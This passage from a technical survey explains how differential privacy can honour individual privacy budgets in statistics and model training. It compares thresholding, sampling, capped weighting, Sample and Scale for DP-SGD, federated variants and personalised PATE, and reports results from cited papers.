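A trusted trainer could try to combine the two approaches by adding a different amount of noise to each contributor's gradient, then releasing only the sum. This would not personalize the protection. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add up, so the released sum is the same as if the trainer had added a single draw of noise with the total variance. An attacker therefore faces the same noise whether they target a strict contributor or a lenient one.

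Because the same noise protects everyone, one person can get stronger protection than another only by contributing less, or less often. For a weighted average of values in a range of width 1, Cyffers and Ziani show that the scale of the shared Laplace noise must be at least the largest value of wᵢ/εᵢ, where wᵢ is contributor i's weight and εᵢ is their privacy budget. For example, with noise of scale 0.0001, a person with a weight of 0.0001 has an epsilon of 1, and a person with a weight of 0.00001 has an epsilon of 0.1. In model training, the trainer can give contributors with smaller budgets a smaller clip norm or a lower sampling rate.

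Each contributor can add a small share of the noise needed on a total, using cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum of many messages. No single trusted party then has to add all the noise, and most of the local model's accuracy loss is avoided. But protection depends only on the total noise, so a contributor who adds a larger share does not get more protection than the others. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that such methods still require some trust in the server.

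### Can contributors privatise text before sending it?

Contributors to a language model mostly provide text, which is harder to add noise to than a number. Some methods convert a sentence into a list of numbers, add noise to the list and turn it back into words. Others replace the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each replacement at random but favoring suitable ones. Epsilon controls how strongly these methods favor suitable replacements.

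*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of rewriting text under local differential privacy. One test sentence came from a customer who had used a product once, found it helpful, and asked the company not to share their name or email address. At an epsilon of 10, one method returned nothing and most of the others returned gibberish. The most fluent result was "I am being used by Asos." At an epsilon of 1,000, one method changed only the capital letters, while another produced an unrelated sentence about the White House.

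Some of this difference comes from the privacy unit. In three of the methods, epsilon applies to each token, so an epsilon of 10 becomes 200 for a 20-token sentence. Two others use one epsilon for the whole sentence.

Li and colleagues also tested how easily the rewritten text could be matched to its original. They showed a language model each output with two possible originals and asked it to pick the right one. It did little better than guessing for the two methods with a sentence-level epsilon, even at epsilons of 1,000 and above, but much better for the token-level methods. However, the researchers could almost perfectly match the sentence-level methods' internal lists of numbers from before and after noise was added. The apparent protection therefore came largely from the poor conversion of those lists back into words, which destroyed the text, and it would not hold against an attacker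 who had the noisy lists.

Raising epsilon did not always bring the output closer to the original text. One method's paraphrases were equally far from it at epsilons of 250, 1,000 and 2,500, because the model writing them kept reverting to the style of its own training data. A contributor who raised their epsilon within that range would weaken their formal privacy guarantee without making their text any more useful.

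The researchers then trained classifiers on the rewritten text and tested them on ordinary text. The sentence-level methods greatly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. The token-level methods preserved more useful information but made it easier to infer a writer's gender. None of the six methods combined readable text with a small epsilon for the whole sentence, which is what contributors to a language model would need.

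Randomising fewer things can limit the damage. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes a program that reduces a document to its core statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. The program replaces these with statements from a public collection and has a language model write a new document from those. This method produced the sentence about Asos. Its output is readable, but at a small epsilon the content can be wrong, and a model trained on it would learn the errors.

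Another option is to protect only the facts that the user wants to hide. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the personal profiles that AI assistants attach to users' requests. Users mark each fact as shared or withheld. The program replaces each withheld fact with a randomly chosen category from a public list, such as a broad occupational group, favouring categories close to the truth. It copies shared facts unchanged unless they would reveal a withheld one. In one example, at a total epsilon of 64, internships in European cultural projects became "Clerical support workers".

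In tests on 500 profiles, this method kept 89% of the shared facts. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% when they revealed no more of the withheld facts than this method did. The improvement comes mainly from leaving the shared facts unchanged rather than from a better way to randomise text. The tests used total epsilons from 2 to 8,192, and the formal guarantee offers little protection at the upper end. Each new randomised version uses more of the budget, although a user can send the same version repeatedly without using any more. The work concerns prompts, and applying it to training data would require someone to divide free text into separate facts and label each one.

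### Noise added by each organisation

Hospitals, banks and schools that hold records on many people can add noise to their own totals. This arrangement lies between the local and central models. People have to trust the organisation that already has their data, but the organisations don't have to trust one another or a central trainer.

Suppose 10,000 values are split equally among K organisations, and each adds Laplace noise to the sum of its own values at an epsilon of 1. The average of all the values then has √K times as much noise as in the central model.

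| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the average | Whom people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| One central party | 0.00014 | The central party |
| Each of 10 organisations | 0.00045 | Their own organisation |
| Each of 100 organisations | 0.0014 | Their own organisation |
| Each of 10,000 contributors | 0.014 | Nobody |

Model training can use the same arrangement through federated learning, in which a server sends a model to several participants, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the updates they return. Liu and colleagues let each organisation set its own epsilon and delta for the records it holds. Each runs DP-SGD locally, with enough noise to stay within its budget over the whole training run, and shares only the noisy updates, so the guarantee holds against the server and the other organisations. Joining the federation uses no more of an organisation's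 privacy budget than training alone, because averaging the updates is post-processing.

If the rest of the training procedure stays the same, the privacy noise in an organisation's model is proportional to 1/(nₖεₖ), where nₖ is its number of records and εₖ is its epsilon. Doubling the number of records therefore reduces the noise as much as doubling epsilon. Averaging the organisations' models reduces the noise further while keeping what the models have learned in common. Each organisation draws its noise independently, so a parameter that is too high in one model is likely to be too low in another, and the errors partly cancel. Averaging K equally noisy models divides the standard deviation of the noise by √K.

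But averaging also blurs differences between organisations. Liu and colleagues tested this tradeoff on data from 23 road sensors, treating each sensor as an organisation that had to identify the type of passing vehicle. Without privacy noise, each sensor did better with its own model than with a shared one. At an epsilon of 1, the shared model did better because reducing the noise mattered more than preserving local detail. Training the shared model further on each sensor's own data, a common way to adapt it, helped less than expected because the extra training brought back noise that averaging had removed.

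They found that a compromise often worked better. Each organisation keeps its own model, but training adds a penalty of (λ/2)·‖wₖ − w̄‖², where wₖ is its list of parameters and w̄ is the average list. At λ = 0 everyone trains alone, and larger values pull the models together. For the simpler task of estimating averages, they prove that the best setting is

λ\* = (σ² + σ_DP²/n) / (nτ²),

where n is the number of records per organisation, σ² is the variance of the data within an organisation, τ² is the variance between organisations, and σ_DP² is the variance of the privacy noise on each organisation's sum. More privacy noise therefore makes it worthwhile to rely more on the others. In the experiments, this method clearly beat both training alone and full averaging at an epsilon of about 0.5 for the road sensors and about 6 for predicting exam scores at 139 schools. Under the strictest privacy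 settings, full averaging could still do better.

These experiments gave every organisation the same epsilon, so they did not directly test personal budgets. Liu and colleagues argue that differences in dataset size affect noise in the same way as differences in epsilon. This is true, but a small organisation also has less data to learn from, whereas a large hospital with a strict budget has plenty of data that it can share only in a very noisy form. They analyse unequal budgets only for averages, where the noisier an organisation's own results are, the more it should rely on the others.

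The results also do not count the privacy loss from choosing λ. Each trial run uses the data again, so trying ten values and keeping the best can multiply epsilon by as much as ten. Randomising the number of trials adds much less privacy loss, but in some simulations even that loss cancelled the advantage over training alone or full averaging.

### When one organisation is much stricter

Simple averaging works poorly when budgets differ widely. If one of the ten organisations in the earlier example, each with 1,000 records, lowers its epsilon from 1 to 0.1, its noise becomes ten times as large, and the noise in the overall average rises from 0.00045 to about 0.0015. Leaving that organisation out would reduce the noise to about 0.00047, but the average would no longer represent the organisation's members.

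A less drastic solution is to use strict participants less often. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the server chooses which participants train in each round based on both their budgets and their data. A participant's budget has to cover every round it joins, so the variance of the noise in each of its updates grows in proportion to the number of those rounds. If the server picks a strict participant a quarter as often, the standard deviation of the noise in each of its updates halves.

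Xu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and by up to 40% on two simpler image sets, compared with selection methods that ignore privacy budgets. Choosing participants this way also gives more influence to those with loose budgets, so the model may work less well for those with strict budgets if their data differ.

### Whose budget is it?

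When an organisation sets the epsilon, everyone in its records gets the same value. A hospital that wanted to let each patient choose would have the same problem as the central model, because its patients share the noise it adds. The guarantee also depends on each person having only one record across all the organisations. Someone with credit cards at three banks, each using an epsilon of 1, could have a total epsilon of 3, and no single bank would know. Liu and colleagues suggest that the banks could use a private matching protocol to find shared customers, but this would itself reduce privacy.

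Organisations may also choose budgets too large to guarantee much. In *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, Liu and Smith (2023) describe how their team used the penalty method to win a pandemic forecasting competition run by the US and UK governments. Their entry predicted infections in a dataset of about 7.7 million people divided among several regions. It used an epsilon above 500, which the team presented as a practical defence, not a rigorous guarantee.

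## How much accuracy do personal budgets recover in simple statistics?

A trusted party that holds everyone's true data can honour personal budgets by leaving out people with strict budgets, including them less often, or giving their data less weight. Researchers have compared these methods most closely on counts and averages, where the error is easy to calculate. For averages, leaving out a few people with very strict budgets usually recovers most of the accuracy that would be lost by applying those budgets to everyone. Sampling and weighting can recover more, especially when budgets vary widely.

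### Thresholding

Thresholding means choosing a cut-off, dropping everyone whose epsilon is below it, and running an ordinary private computation on the rest with the cut-off as the common epsilon. The result does not depend on the people dropped, and everyone else gets at least the protection they asked for.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a population average from values that lie in a range of width 1. If a cut-off of ε leaves n people, the mean squared error in the worst case is

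1/(4n) + 2/(εn)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error. A value in a range of width 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and averaging n values divides that by n. The second term is the variance of Laplace noise with scale 1/(εn). A higher cut-off allows a larger epsilon but leaves fewer people, so the analyst calculates the error for each epsilon on the list and picks the cut-off with the smallest error. The calculation uses only the budgets, so it causes no privacy loss if the budgets are public. Setting the cut-off at the lowest epsilon keeps everyone and applies the strictest budget to the whole dataset.

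### Sampling strict contributors less often

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a method that keeps some of the strict contributors. The analyst chooses a threshold t and includes everyone whose epsilon is at least t. A person with a smaller epsilon enters the computation with probability

π = (e^ε − 1)/(e^t − 1).

The analyst then runs any private algorithm with an epsilon of t on the people selected. With t = 1, someone with an epsilon of 0.5 is selected with a probability of 0.649/1.718, or about 0.38.

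This applies the earlier sampling formula in reverse. Including a record with probability π reduces its epsilon from t to ln(1 + π(e^t − 1)), and the chosen π makes this value equal to ε. The method changes only the input, so it works with any private algorithm.

Sampling adds its own error because it discards data at random. Jorgensen and colleagues give the example of counting a trait that 20 of 200 people have. Of the 200, 65% have an epsilon of 0.1 and the rest have an epsilon of 1. With t = 1, each person with an epsilon of 0.1 has only a 6% chance of being selected. The expected squared error is about 152, of which 150 comes from discarding people and 2 from noise. Lowering t to 0.2 raises the chance of selection to 48%. The error from noise rises to 50, but the total falls to 100.

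Discarding people causes error mostly by making the count too low, which the analyst could often correct. With t = 1, the method keeps 39% of people on average. If budgets are unrelated to the trait, dividing the noisy count by 0.39 would reduce the squared error from 152 to about 42. With a similar correction, thresholding would have a squared error of about 50. Averages don't need this correction because the analyst already divides by the number of people kept.

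Jorgensen and colleagues did not rescale their counts, and in their experiments sampling worked well only when the trait was rare. On 1,000 synthetic records, it had the lowest error when fewer than about a tenth of people had the trait. As the trait became more common, sampling soon did worse than applying the strictest budget to everyone. A second method did better on these counts. It picks an answer at random, favoring answers that would become true by changing the records of people whose epsilons add up to less. When 30% of people had the trait, this method had less than half the error of the next best.

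Sampling did much better on medians, since dropping people at random rarely moves the middle value far. It also did well at predicting income from 100,000 US census records with linear regression. When half the people were in the strictest group, its typical error was about 36% lower than thresholding's. It beat the simpler methods only when the lowest budgets were below about 0.3.

However, these experiments tested thresholding only with a cut-off of 1, the highest budget in the population, which keeps 9% of the data in the default mix. For an average over 1,000 people with those budgets, the error formula gives about 0.0030 at a cut-off of 1 and about 0.00065 at a cut-off of 0.13, which keeps about 660 people. Regression needs more noise than an average, so its best cut-off would probably be higher than 0.13. Still, the 36% lead does not show that sampling would beat a well-chosen cut-off.

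The choice of t matters just as much for sampling. If one person has an epsilon of 10, everyone else has 0.1, and the analyst sets t to the highest budget, each of the others has about a five-in-a-million chance of being selected. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest setting t to the average budget instead, which helped with counts but did worse in the regression.

### Weighting, and why it needs a cap

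Weighting uses everyone's data but gives contributors who ask for stronger privacy less influence on the result. The largest ratio of weight to epsilon determines the shared noise. Making each person's weight proportional to their epsilon keeps that noise as small as possible and gives everyone exactly the protection they asked for.

But purely proportional weights fail when a few people have very large budgets. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* gives the example of 999 people with an epsilon of 0.1 and one person with no privacy limit. All the weight goes to that person, and the worst-case squared error is 1/4, no better than guessing the middle of the range.

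The paper's solution is to cap the budgets before calculating the weights. The analyst treats every epsilon above a cap τ as if it were τ. If s is the sum of the capped budgets and q is the sum of their squares, each person's weight is their capped budget divided by s, and the worst-case squared error is

q/(4s²) + 2/s².

The first term is again sampling error, which grows when a few people have most of the weight, and the second is noise. The analyst chooses the τ that makes the total smallest. To find it, a program goes through the budgets from smallest to largest, updating s and q. It stops when the next budget is larger than (q + 8)/s and uses (q + 8)/s as the cap. In the example with one unlimited contributor, the cap is about 0.18 and the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.00045.

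People whose budgets are above the cap get more protection than they asked for. If 1,000 people choose an epsilon of 0.1 and the others choose anything from 0.5 to unlimited, the others all get 0.18. Giving them less protection would not make the estimate more accurate, because relying too heavily on their data would add more error than the lower noise would remove. An organisation that only wants an average would therefore gain nothing by persuading these people to raise their budgets from 0.5 to 8.

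Contributors with strict budgets also reduce noise much more with a trusted analyst than in the local model that Aliakbarpour and colleagues studied. Matching one person with an epsilon of 1 takes 100 people with an epsilon of 0.1 in the local model, but only ten with a trusted analyst, because the noise then depends on the sum of the budgets.

*Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* compares the methods on 1,000 simulated people whose budgets range from about 0.02 to 7.4. The mean squared error was about 0.0061 when applying the strictest budget to everyone, 0.0015 with sampling, 0.00012 with purely proportional weights and 0.00009 with capped weights. The comparison did not include thresholding, but the error formula suggests that a well-chosen cut-off would have given an error of roughly 0.00017, about twice that of capped weights.

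The paper also proves that no other private method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. That constant is over 200,000, so the proof does not rule out much better methods. The paper's simulations suggest the true constant is far smaller.

### Three groups of 1,000 people

In the first group, 100 people have an epsilon of 0.01 and 900 have an epsilon of 1. Applying the strictest budget to everyone gives a squared error of 1/4,000 + 2/(0.01 × 1,000)², or 0.02025, nearly all of it from the added noise. Dropping the 100 people with that budget gives 1/3,600 + 2/900², or 0.000280. The typical error, which is the square root of the squared error, falls from about 0.14 to 0.017 for data with a range of width 1.

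Weighting lowers the squared error by only about 0.2% compared with thresholding, and it still rounds to 0.000280. The best cap is above 1, so nobody's budget is reduced, and the 100 strict people together get about 0.1% of the weight.

In the second group, 500 people have an epsilon of 0.1 and 500 have an epsilon of 1. Using everyone at 0.1 gives a squared error of 1/4,000 + 2/100², or 0.00045. Dropping the 500 people at 0.1 gives 0.00051, so the best single budget is the strictest one. With weighting, the best cap is 0.1 + 8/(500 × 0.1), or 0.26. The capped budgets add up to 180 and their squares to 38.8, which gives a squared error of 0.00036.

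Weighting therefore reduces the squared error by 20% and the typical error by about 10%. The 500 people who accepted an epsilon of 1 get an effective epsilon of only 0.26, although they have 72% of the total weight.

The third group has Jorgensen and colleagues' default mix of budgets, which ranges from 0.01 to 1, with just over half of people at 0.2 or below. Weighting helps more here, with a squared error about 42% lower than the best cut-off's and a typical error about a quarter lower.

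| Budgets of the 1,000 people | Strictest budget for everyone | Best thresholding | Capped weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.01, 900 at 1 | 0.02025 | 0.000280 | 0.000280 |
| 500 at 0.1, 500 at 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.00036 |
| Spread from 0.01 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.00065 | 0.00038 |

The advantage of weighting also depends on dataset size. If the second group had 50,000 people at each budget instead of 500, the best cap would be about 0.102, and weighting and thresholding would have practically the same error. Privacy noise shrinks faster than sampling error as a dataset grows, so with enough people the analyst can use the strictest budget for everyone and lose almost no accuracy.

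### How far behind can thresholding fall?

Much of the research on personal budgets compares new methods with applying the strictest budget to everyone. Cyffers and Ziani argue that this makes personalisation look better than it is, because an analyst could drop the people with the strictest budgets. They compare the squared error of this approach, called thresholding, at its best cut-off with that of weighting at its best cap.

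When some people have the same epsilon and the rest of the data is public, thresholding has at most twice the error of weighting. Let a be the error from using only the private data and b the error from using only the public data. The best weighting has error ab/(a + b), which is at least half the smaller of a and b, and thresholding can always match the smaller.

Thresholding has close to twice the error of weighting only when both sources are about equally informative. In one example, 10,000 people have an epsilon of 0.001 and 12 people's data is public. The 12 public records are about as informative as the 10,000 private ones, and thresholding has about 1.95 times the error of weighting. The ratio falls quickly towards 1 as one source becomes more informative than the other.

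Cyffers and Ziani prove that the ratio is at most 4 when there are two finite budgets. Quadrupling the data would also cut squared error fourfold, as would doubling everyone's epsilon where noise is the main source of error. In the two-budget groups above, the ratios were only about 1.002 and 1.25.

With more budget levels, no fixed limit holds. Cyffers and Ziani construct a population in which one person has an epsilon of 1, two people have 1/2, four have 1/4, and so on. Ten such groups contain 1,023 people. The noise under thresholding depends on the cut-off multiplied by the number of people kept. A cut-off of 1 keeps one person, which gives a product of 1, and a cut-off of 1/2 keeps three, which gives 1.5. The product stays below 2 however low the cut-off is, so the noise variance is always above 1/2.

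Weighting can combine the budgets of all ten groups. Each group's budgets sum to 1, so s = 10 and the noise variance is 2/10², or 0.02. Sampling error brings the total error to about 0.025, around 20 times smaller than the error of thresholding. For m groups built this way, the error of thresholding is at least m²/5 times that of weighting. The number of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of people, n, so this ratio can grow in proportion to log² n.

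Cyffers and Ziani prove that the ratio cannot grow any faster. It is at most m² for m budget levels, and at most (1 + log₂ n)² for n people. With m levels, the sum s has m parts, and some cut-off always captures at least 1/m of s. The noise scale is then at most m times larger than with weighting, and the variance at most m² times larger. A service with three privacy levels would therefore have a ratio of at most 9.

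In the ten-group example, thresholding does worse than guessing the middle of the range, which has a squared error of at most 0.25. With ten times as many people in every group, both methods are much more accurate, but thresholding's error is still about 11 times as large as weighting's (about 0.0050 versus 0.00047). The gap does require a wide range of budgets, in this case from about 0.002 to 1, with many more people at the strict end.

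Cyffers and Ziani conclude that full personalisation brings modest gains in most practical scenarios. That is right for the first two groups of 1,000 people, but the third group's 42% reduction in squared error could matter to a small medical study. Thresholding is also more practical in some ways, because the analyst has only one epsilon to explain and audit, and can adjust more easily when people join or leave.

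### When strict people have different data

All these error formulas assume that budgets are unrelated to the data. If the two are related, unequal weights cause the bias described earlier. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2024) shows that the worst-case bias depends on how far the weights are from equal.

This bias can reverse the ranking of the methods. Suppose that in the second group above, all 500 strict people have the value 0 and all 500 lenient people have the value 1. The true average is 0.5, but the weighted estimate would be about 0.72, and dropping the strict half would give about 1. Using the strictest budget for everyone avoids this bias and adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. In the first group, dropping the 100 strict people could shift the average by at most 0.1, which is still less than the standard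 deviation of the noise from using everyone at an epsilon of 0.01, about 0.14.

Chaudhuri and Courtade tested this problem on the salaries of about 50,000 University of California employees, divided into 12 pay bands. They gave people in the highest and lowest bands stricter budgets and used each method to estimate the share of employees in every band. When everyone had the strictest budget, the largest error in any band stayed below 1.00 in 95% of runs, which is useless for a share between 0 and 1. That limit fell to 0.46 with sampling, 0.27 with proportional weights, and 0.12 with weights chosen to balance noise against bias. It was 0.42 when each contributor added noise separately, slightly better than sampling by a trusted analyst. These results also depend on budgets that the researchers invented, and the comparison again left out thresholding.

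### Beyond averages

*Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (Acharya, Boenisch and colleagues, 2024) applies weighting to ridge regression, which predicts a number from several characteristics and penalises large coefficients. The method weights each person's prediction error in proportion to their epsilon and adds noise once, to the finished coefficients. The noise depends on the sum of everyone's budgets instead of the strictest budget multiplied by the number of people.

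On a dataset of individual medical costs, weighting reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of about 80 to more than 1,000 compared with applying the strictest budget to everyone. It also beat sampling by up to about 20%, but the 20% lead appeared where the penalty was too weak and both methods made enormous errors. With costs scaled to a range from 0 to 1 and the best penalty tested for each method, the squared error was 0.055 for weighting and 0.056 for sampling, compared with 0.009 without privacy. This experiment did not test thresholding either, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from personalisation and how much from no longer setting the noise by the strictest person's budget.

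Cyffers and Ziani expect their conclusion to hold for other tasks, but they have proved it only for averages with Laplace noise and a delta of zero. Nobody has worked out the best method for personal budgets even in linear regression. With Gaussian noise, privacy losses can add up more slowly, and the gap between thresholding and weighting might grow more slowly with the number of budget levels. Averages are a natural starting point for studying model training, where each step releases a noisy sum of gradients, but more accurate sums do not guarantee a correspondingly better model.

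## How are personal budgets built into model training?

A trainer can honour different epsilons in one DP-SGD run by giving contributors with stricter budgets a lower sampling rate or a smaller clip norm. Boenisch and colleagues developed these options into two methods, called Sample and Scale. With budgets from 1 to 3, small models trained with either method were about one to five percentage points more accurate than models trained with the strictest budget for everyone. The gains were smaller at looser budgets. The model can also work badly for contributors with strict budgets if their data differ from everyone else's.

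Both methods rely on the same bound. Over T steps with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ, the privacy loss is at most

2αT · q²/σ².

This loss is measured under Rényi differential privacy, a form of accounting with a parameter α. The trainer converts the result to an ordinary epsilon and delta at the end. For a fixed number of steps, the loss depends only on the ratio of q to σ. Sample varies q across contributors, and Scale varies the effective σ. Boenisch and colleagues assume that each contributor supplies one training example.

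### Sample: using strict data less often

Jorgensen and colleagues' sampling method discards some strict contributors once, before the computation starts. Sample draws again at every training step, so nearly everyone's data gets used at some point. The trainer first chooses the average batch size and the number of steps, and a program then finds the sampling rates:

1. It starts with the noise multiplier that standard DP-SGD would need to give everyone the strictest epsilon.
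2. For each budget, it finds the sampling rate that would use up exactly that epsilon by the end of training. The strictest group gets the standard rate and everyone else gets a higher one, so the batches are too large.
3. It lowers the noise multiplier slightly and recalculates the rates. With less noise, every group has to appear less often to stay within its budget.
4. It repeats the third step until the average rate matches the chosen batch size.

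Training uses one noise multiplier for everyone and one sampling rate for each budget. The lower noise makes the model more accurate, and the batches stay the same size.

### Scale: clipping strict gradients harder

Scale keeps the same sampling rate for everyone. For each budget p, a program calculates σₚ, the noise multiplier that standard DP-SGD would need if everyone had that budget. It then sets a shared noise multiplier and a clip norm for each group:

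σ_scale = 1 / Σₚ(fₚ/σₚ) and cₚ = c · σ_scale/σₚ,

where fₚ is the share of contributors with budget p and c is the clip norm that works best in standard DP-SGD. The first formula keeps the average clip norm equal to c. The trainer adds noise with standard deviation σ_scale · c to the whole sum. Compared with a gradient of maximum length cₚ, that noise is exactly σₚ times as large, which is what budget p requires. A contributor with a looser budget has a longer maximum gradient, so the same noise hides it less.

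Boenisch and colleagues calculated the settings for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They randomly assigned each image a budget of 1, 2 or 3, in the proportions that Alaggan and colleagues took from a survey. Training took 1,465 steps of about 1,024 images each.

| Personal budget | Share of images | Sampling rate under Sample | Average uses of each image under Sample | Clip norm under Scale |
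|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% | 18 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.2% | 32 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 23% | 3.1% | 45 | 0.574 |
| Standard DP-SGD, 1 for everyone | 100% | 2.0% | 30 | 0.4 |

Standard DP-SGD needs a noise multiplier of 3.29 here. Sample reduces it to 1.97 and Scale to 2.01, both about 40% lower. (The paper gives 2.244 for Scale, but only 2.01 fits its formula and clip norms.) Tripling a contributor's epsilon allows about 2.6 times as many uses of their data under Sample, or a clip norm about 2.4 times as large under Scale, so their influence less than triples.

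The privacy proof treats each budget group separately. For any one example, the run is ordinary DP-SGD with the sampling rate or noise multiplier of that example's group, so the standard analysis gives each group's epsilon.

Boenisch and colleagues rejected the more obvious approach of filling each batch from a single budget group and adding only the noise that group needs, because it weakens the protection that sampling provides. A batch of 1,024 images is 2% of the whole dataset but 6% of the 17,000 images with the strictest budgets. Each group would take part in fewer steps, but this would not offset the higher sampling rate, because privacy loss grows with the square of the sampling rate and only in proportion to the number of steps. Copying the examples of contributors with looser budgets also weakens privacy, because several copies can land in the same batch and multiply the sensitivity.

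Neither Sample nor Scale adds much computing time. In one test, standard training took 404 seconds, Sample 406 and Scale 414. The settings only have to be found once, which took about two minutes for Sample and 35 seconds for Scale with 128 different budgets.

### How much more accurate were the models?

Boenisch and colleagues tested both methods in 2023, mostly on small networks. The table shows their results with the same survey proportions. The baseline gives everyone the strictest budget.

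| Task | Budgets | Baseline | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1, 2, 3 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1, 2, 3 | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1, 2, 3 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |
| Language of a surname | 1, 2, 3 | 60.9% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), larger network | 5, 7.5, 10 | 47.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 5, 7.5, 10 | 72.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
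| Sentence pairs (SNLI), fine-tuned BERT | 5, 7.5, 10 | 75.9% | 76.1% | 76.5% |

BERT is a language model, and the SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sample's gain on SNLI was 0.2 points, less than the baseline's standard deviation between runs. Gains were below 1.5 points on all three tasks with budgets of 5 and above, probably because the strictest contributors already had an epsilon of 5, so there was less noise to remove.

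The five-point gain on CIFAR-10 also depends on tuning. Boenisch and colleagues searched separately for the best training settings for each method, and Sample's best run took twice as many steps as the baseline. With the baseline's settings, both new methods reached only about 54.9% accuracy, a gain of two points. The baseline was tuned too, so the five-point gain fairly compares each method at its best. But every trial run on private data uses some of the privacy budget, and the best settings change with the mix of budgets. A trainer who cannot run a new search should expect a gain closer to two points.

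Sample's measured gain also depends on the baseline. A trainer could simply drop the contributors with the strictest budgets, as Cyffers and Ziani argued for averages. Boenisch and colleagues tested this approach, called thresholding, on MNIST by removing everyone with a budget of 1 and training on the rest with an epsilon of 2. Applying the strictest budget to everyone gave 96.8% accuracy. When 34% of contributors had the strictest budget, thresholding reached 97.6% and Sample 97.8%, so thresholding achieved about four fifths of Sample's gain. When 54% had the strictest budget, thresholding reached 97.1% and Sample 97.6%, so thresholding achieved only about two fifths of the gain. Training on one budget group after another, starting with the strictest, reached 97.4% in the first case and 97.3% in the second.

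These differences are small, and the task is easy. Boenisch and colleagues did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, where thresholding might also recover much of the gain.

An epsilon of 3 for everyone would give most contributors less privacy than they were promised, but it shows roughly how much accuracy is available. At that setting, Boenisch and colleagues' results for the ten MNIST digits average about 98.2%. Sample, at 97.8%, therefore achieves nearly three quarters of the accuracy gain from raising everyone's epsilon from 1 to 3.

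### Sampling whole devices

*Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) applies the Sample method to federated learning. Each contributor is a device with many examples, and its epsilon covers all of them. In each of 420 rounds, the server picks about 30 devices, choosing those with looser budgets more often. It clips each device's update and adds the same amount of noise to their sum.

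The results include cases where everyone has the loosest budget and cases where everyone has the strictest. The figures below are for the 34%, 43% and 23% mix. In the uneven versions, different devices hold different kinds of data.

| Data | Budgets | Strictest for everyone | Personal budgets | Loosest for everyone | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly spread | 1, 2, 3 | 93.9% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
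| Digits, uneven | 1, 2, 3 | 90.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| House numbers, evenly spread | 10, 20, 30 | 76.5% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 10, 20, 30 | 38.4% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 10, 20, 30 | 16.8% | 26.5% | 30.1% | 44.2% |

Personal budgets recovered about half to nine tenths of the accuracy gap between the strictest and loosest settings. Personalizing the budgets did not help when all of them were too small for the task. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the models for house numbers and CIFAR-10 did no better than random guessing, so the table uses budgets ten times as large. CIFAR-10 had only 500 devices, so the noise was large compared with the combined updates.

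Lange and colleagues also compared their sampling method with an earlier federated version of Scale, in a setting where 95% of devices had an epsilon of 0.6 and the rest had no privacy limit. Sampling reached 90.8% accuracy on the digits, and the earlier method reached 86.9%. The 86.9% comes from a different paper's experiment, so some of the difference may have other causes. When Boenisch and colleagues compared sampling and Scale directly, the results were nearly equal, and combining the two methods on MNIST brought no further gain.

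### Methods that do not change DP-SGD

Personal budgets can also work with PATE, a different kind of private training. The trainer divides the private data among many "teacher" models and trains each one without noise. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public, unlabelled examples. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to each vote count, publishes only the winning label, and trains a "student" model on the labelled examples. Each label uses up some of the privacy budget, so a larger budget allows more labels.

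*Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to personalise this process. Upsampling gives copies of a lenient contributor's data to several teachers, so that person can influence several votes. Weighting assigns contributors with the same budget to the same teachers and gives more weight to the votes of teachers trained on lenient contributors' data. A contributor's privacy loss grows with the square of the number of copies or of the weight. Labelling stops as soon as any contributor's budget runs out, so the trainer tries to choose the number of copies or the weights so that all the budgets run out at about the same time.

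In one MNIST test with 250 teachers, half the contributors had a privacy budget (epsilon) of 0.69 and half had 2.08. Weighting produced 890 labels, compared with 257 when everyone had the strictest budget, and the student's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Upsampling produced 414 labels. When only a quarter of contributors had the larger budget, upsampling produced 231, fewer than the ordinary method did.

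Boenisch and colleagues found DP-SGD with personal budgets more accurate than personalised PATE on all three image tasks they compared. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, personalised PATE reached 33% accuracy and the DP-SGD method Sample reached 55%. The researchers left out training techniques that usually improve PATE students, so the true difference may be smaller. PATE also requires suitable public data, which a trainer may not have.

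Neither approach comes with a formula that predicts the accuracy of the finished model. Acharya and colleagues derived one for ridge regression, the method described earlier that weights each person's prediction error in proportion to their epsilon. Suppose the true relationship is linear, with coefficients θ\* and random errors of standard deviation s. With probability at least 1 − β, the private coefficients differ from θ\* by at most

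‖θ\*‖/(1 + μ/λ) + (1/η)(d + √(2d/β)) + (s/λ)√(2d/β) · ‖w‖.

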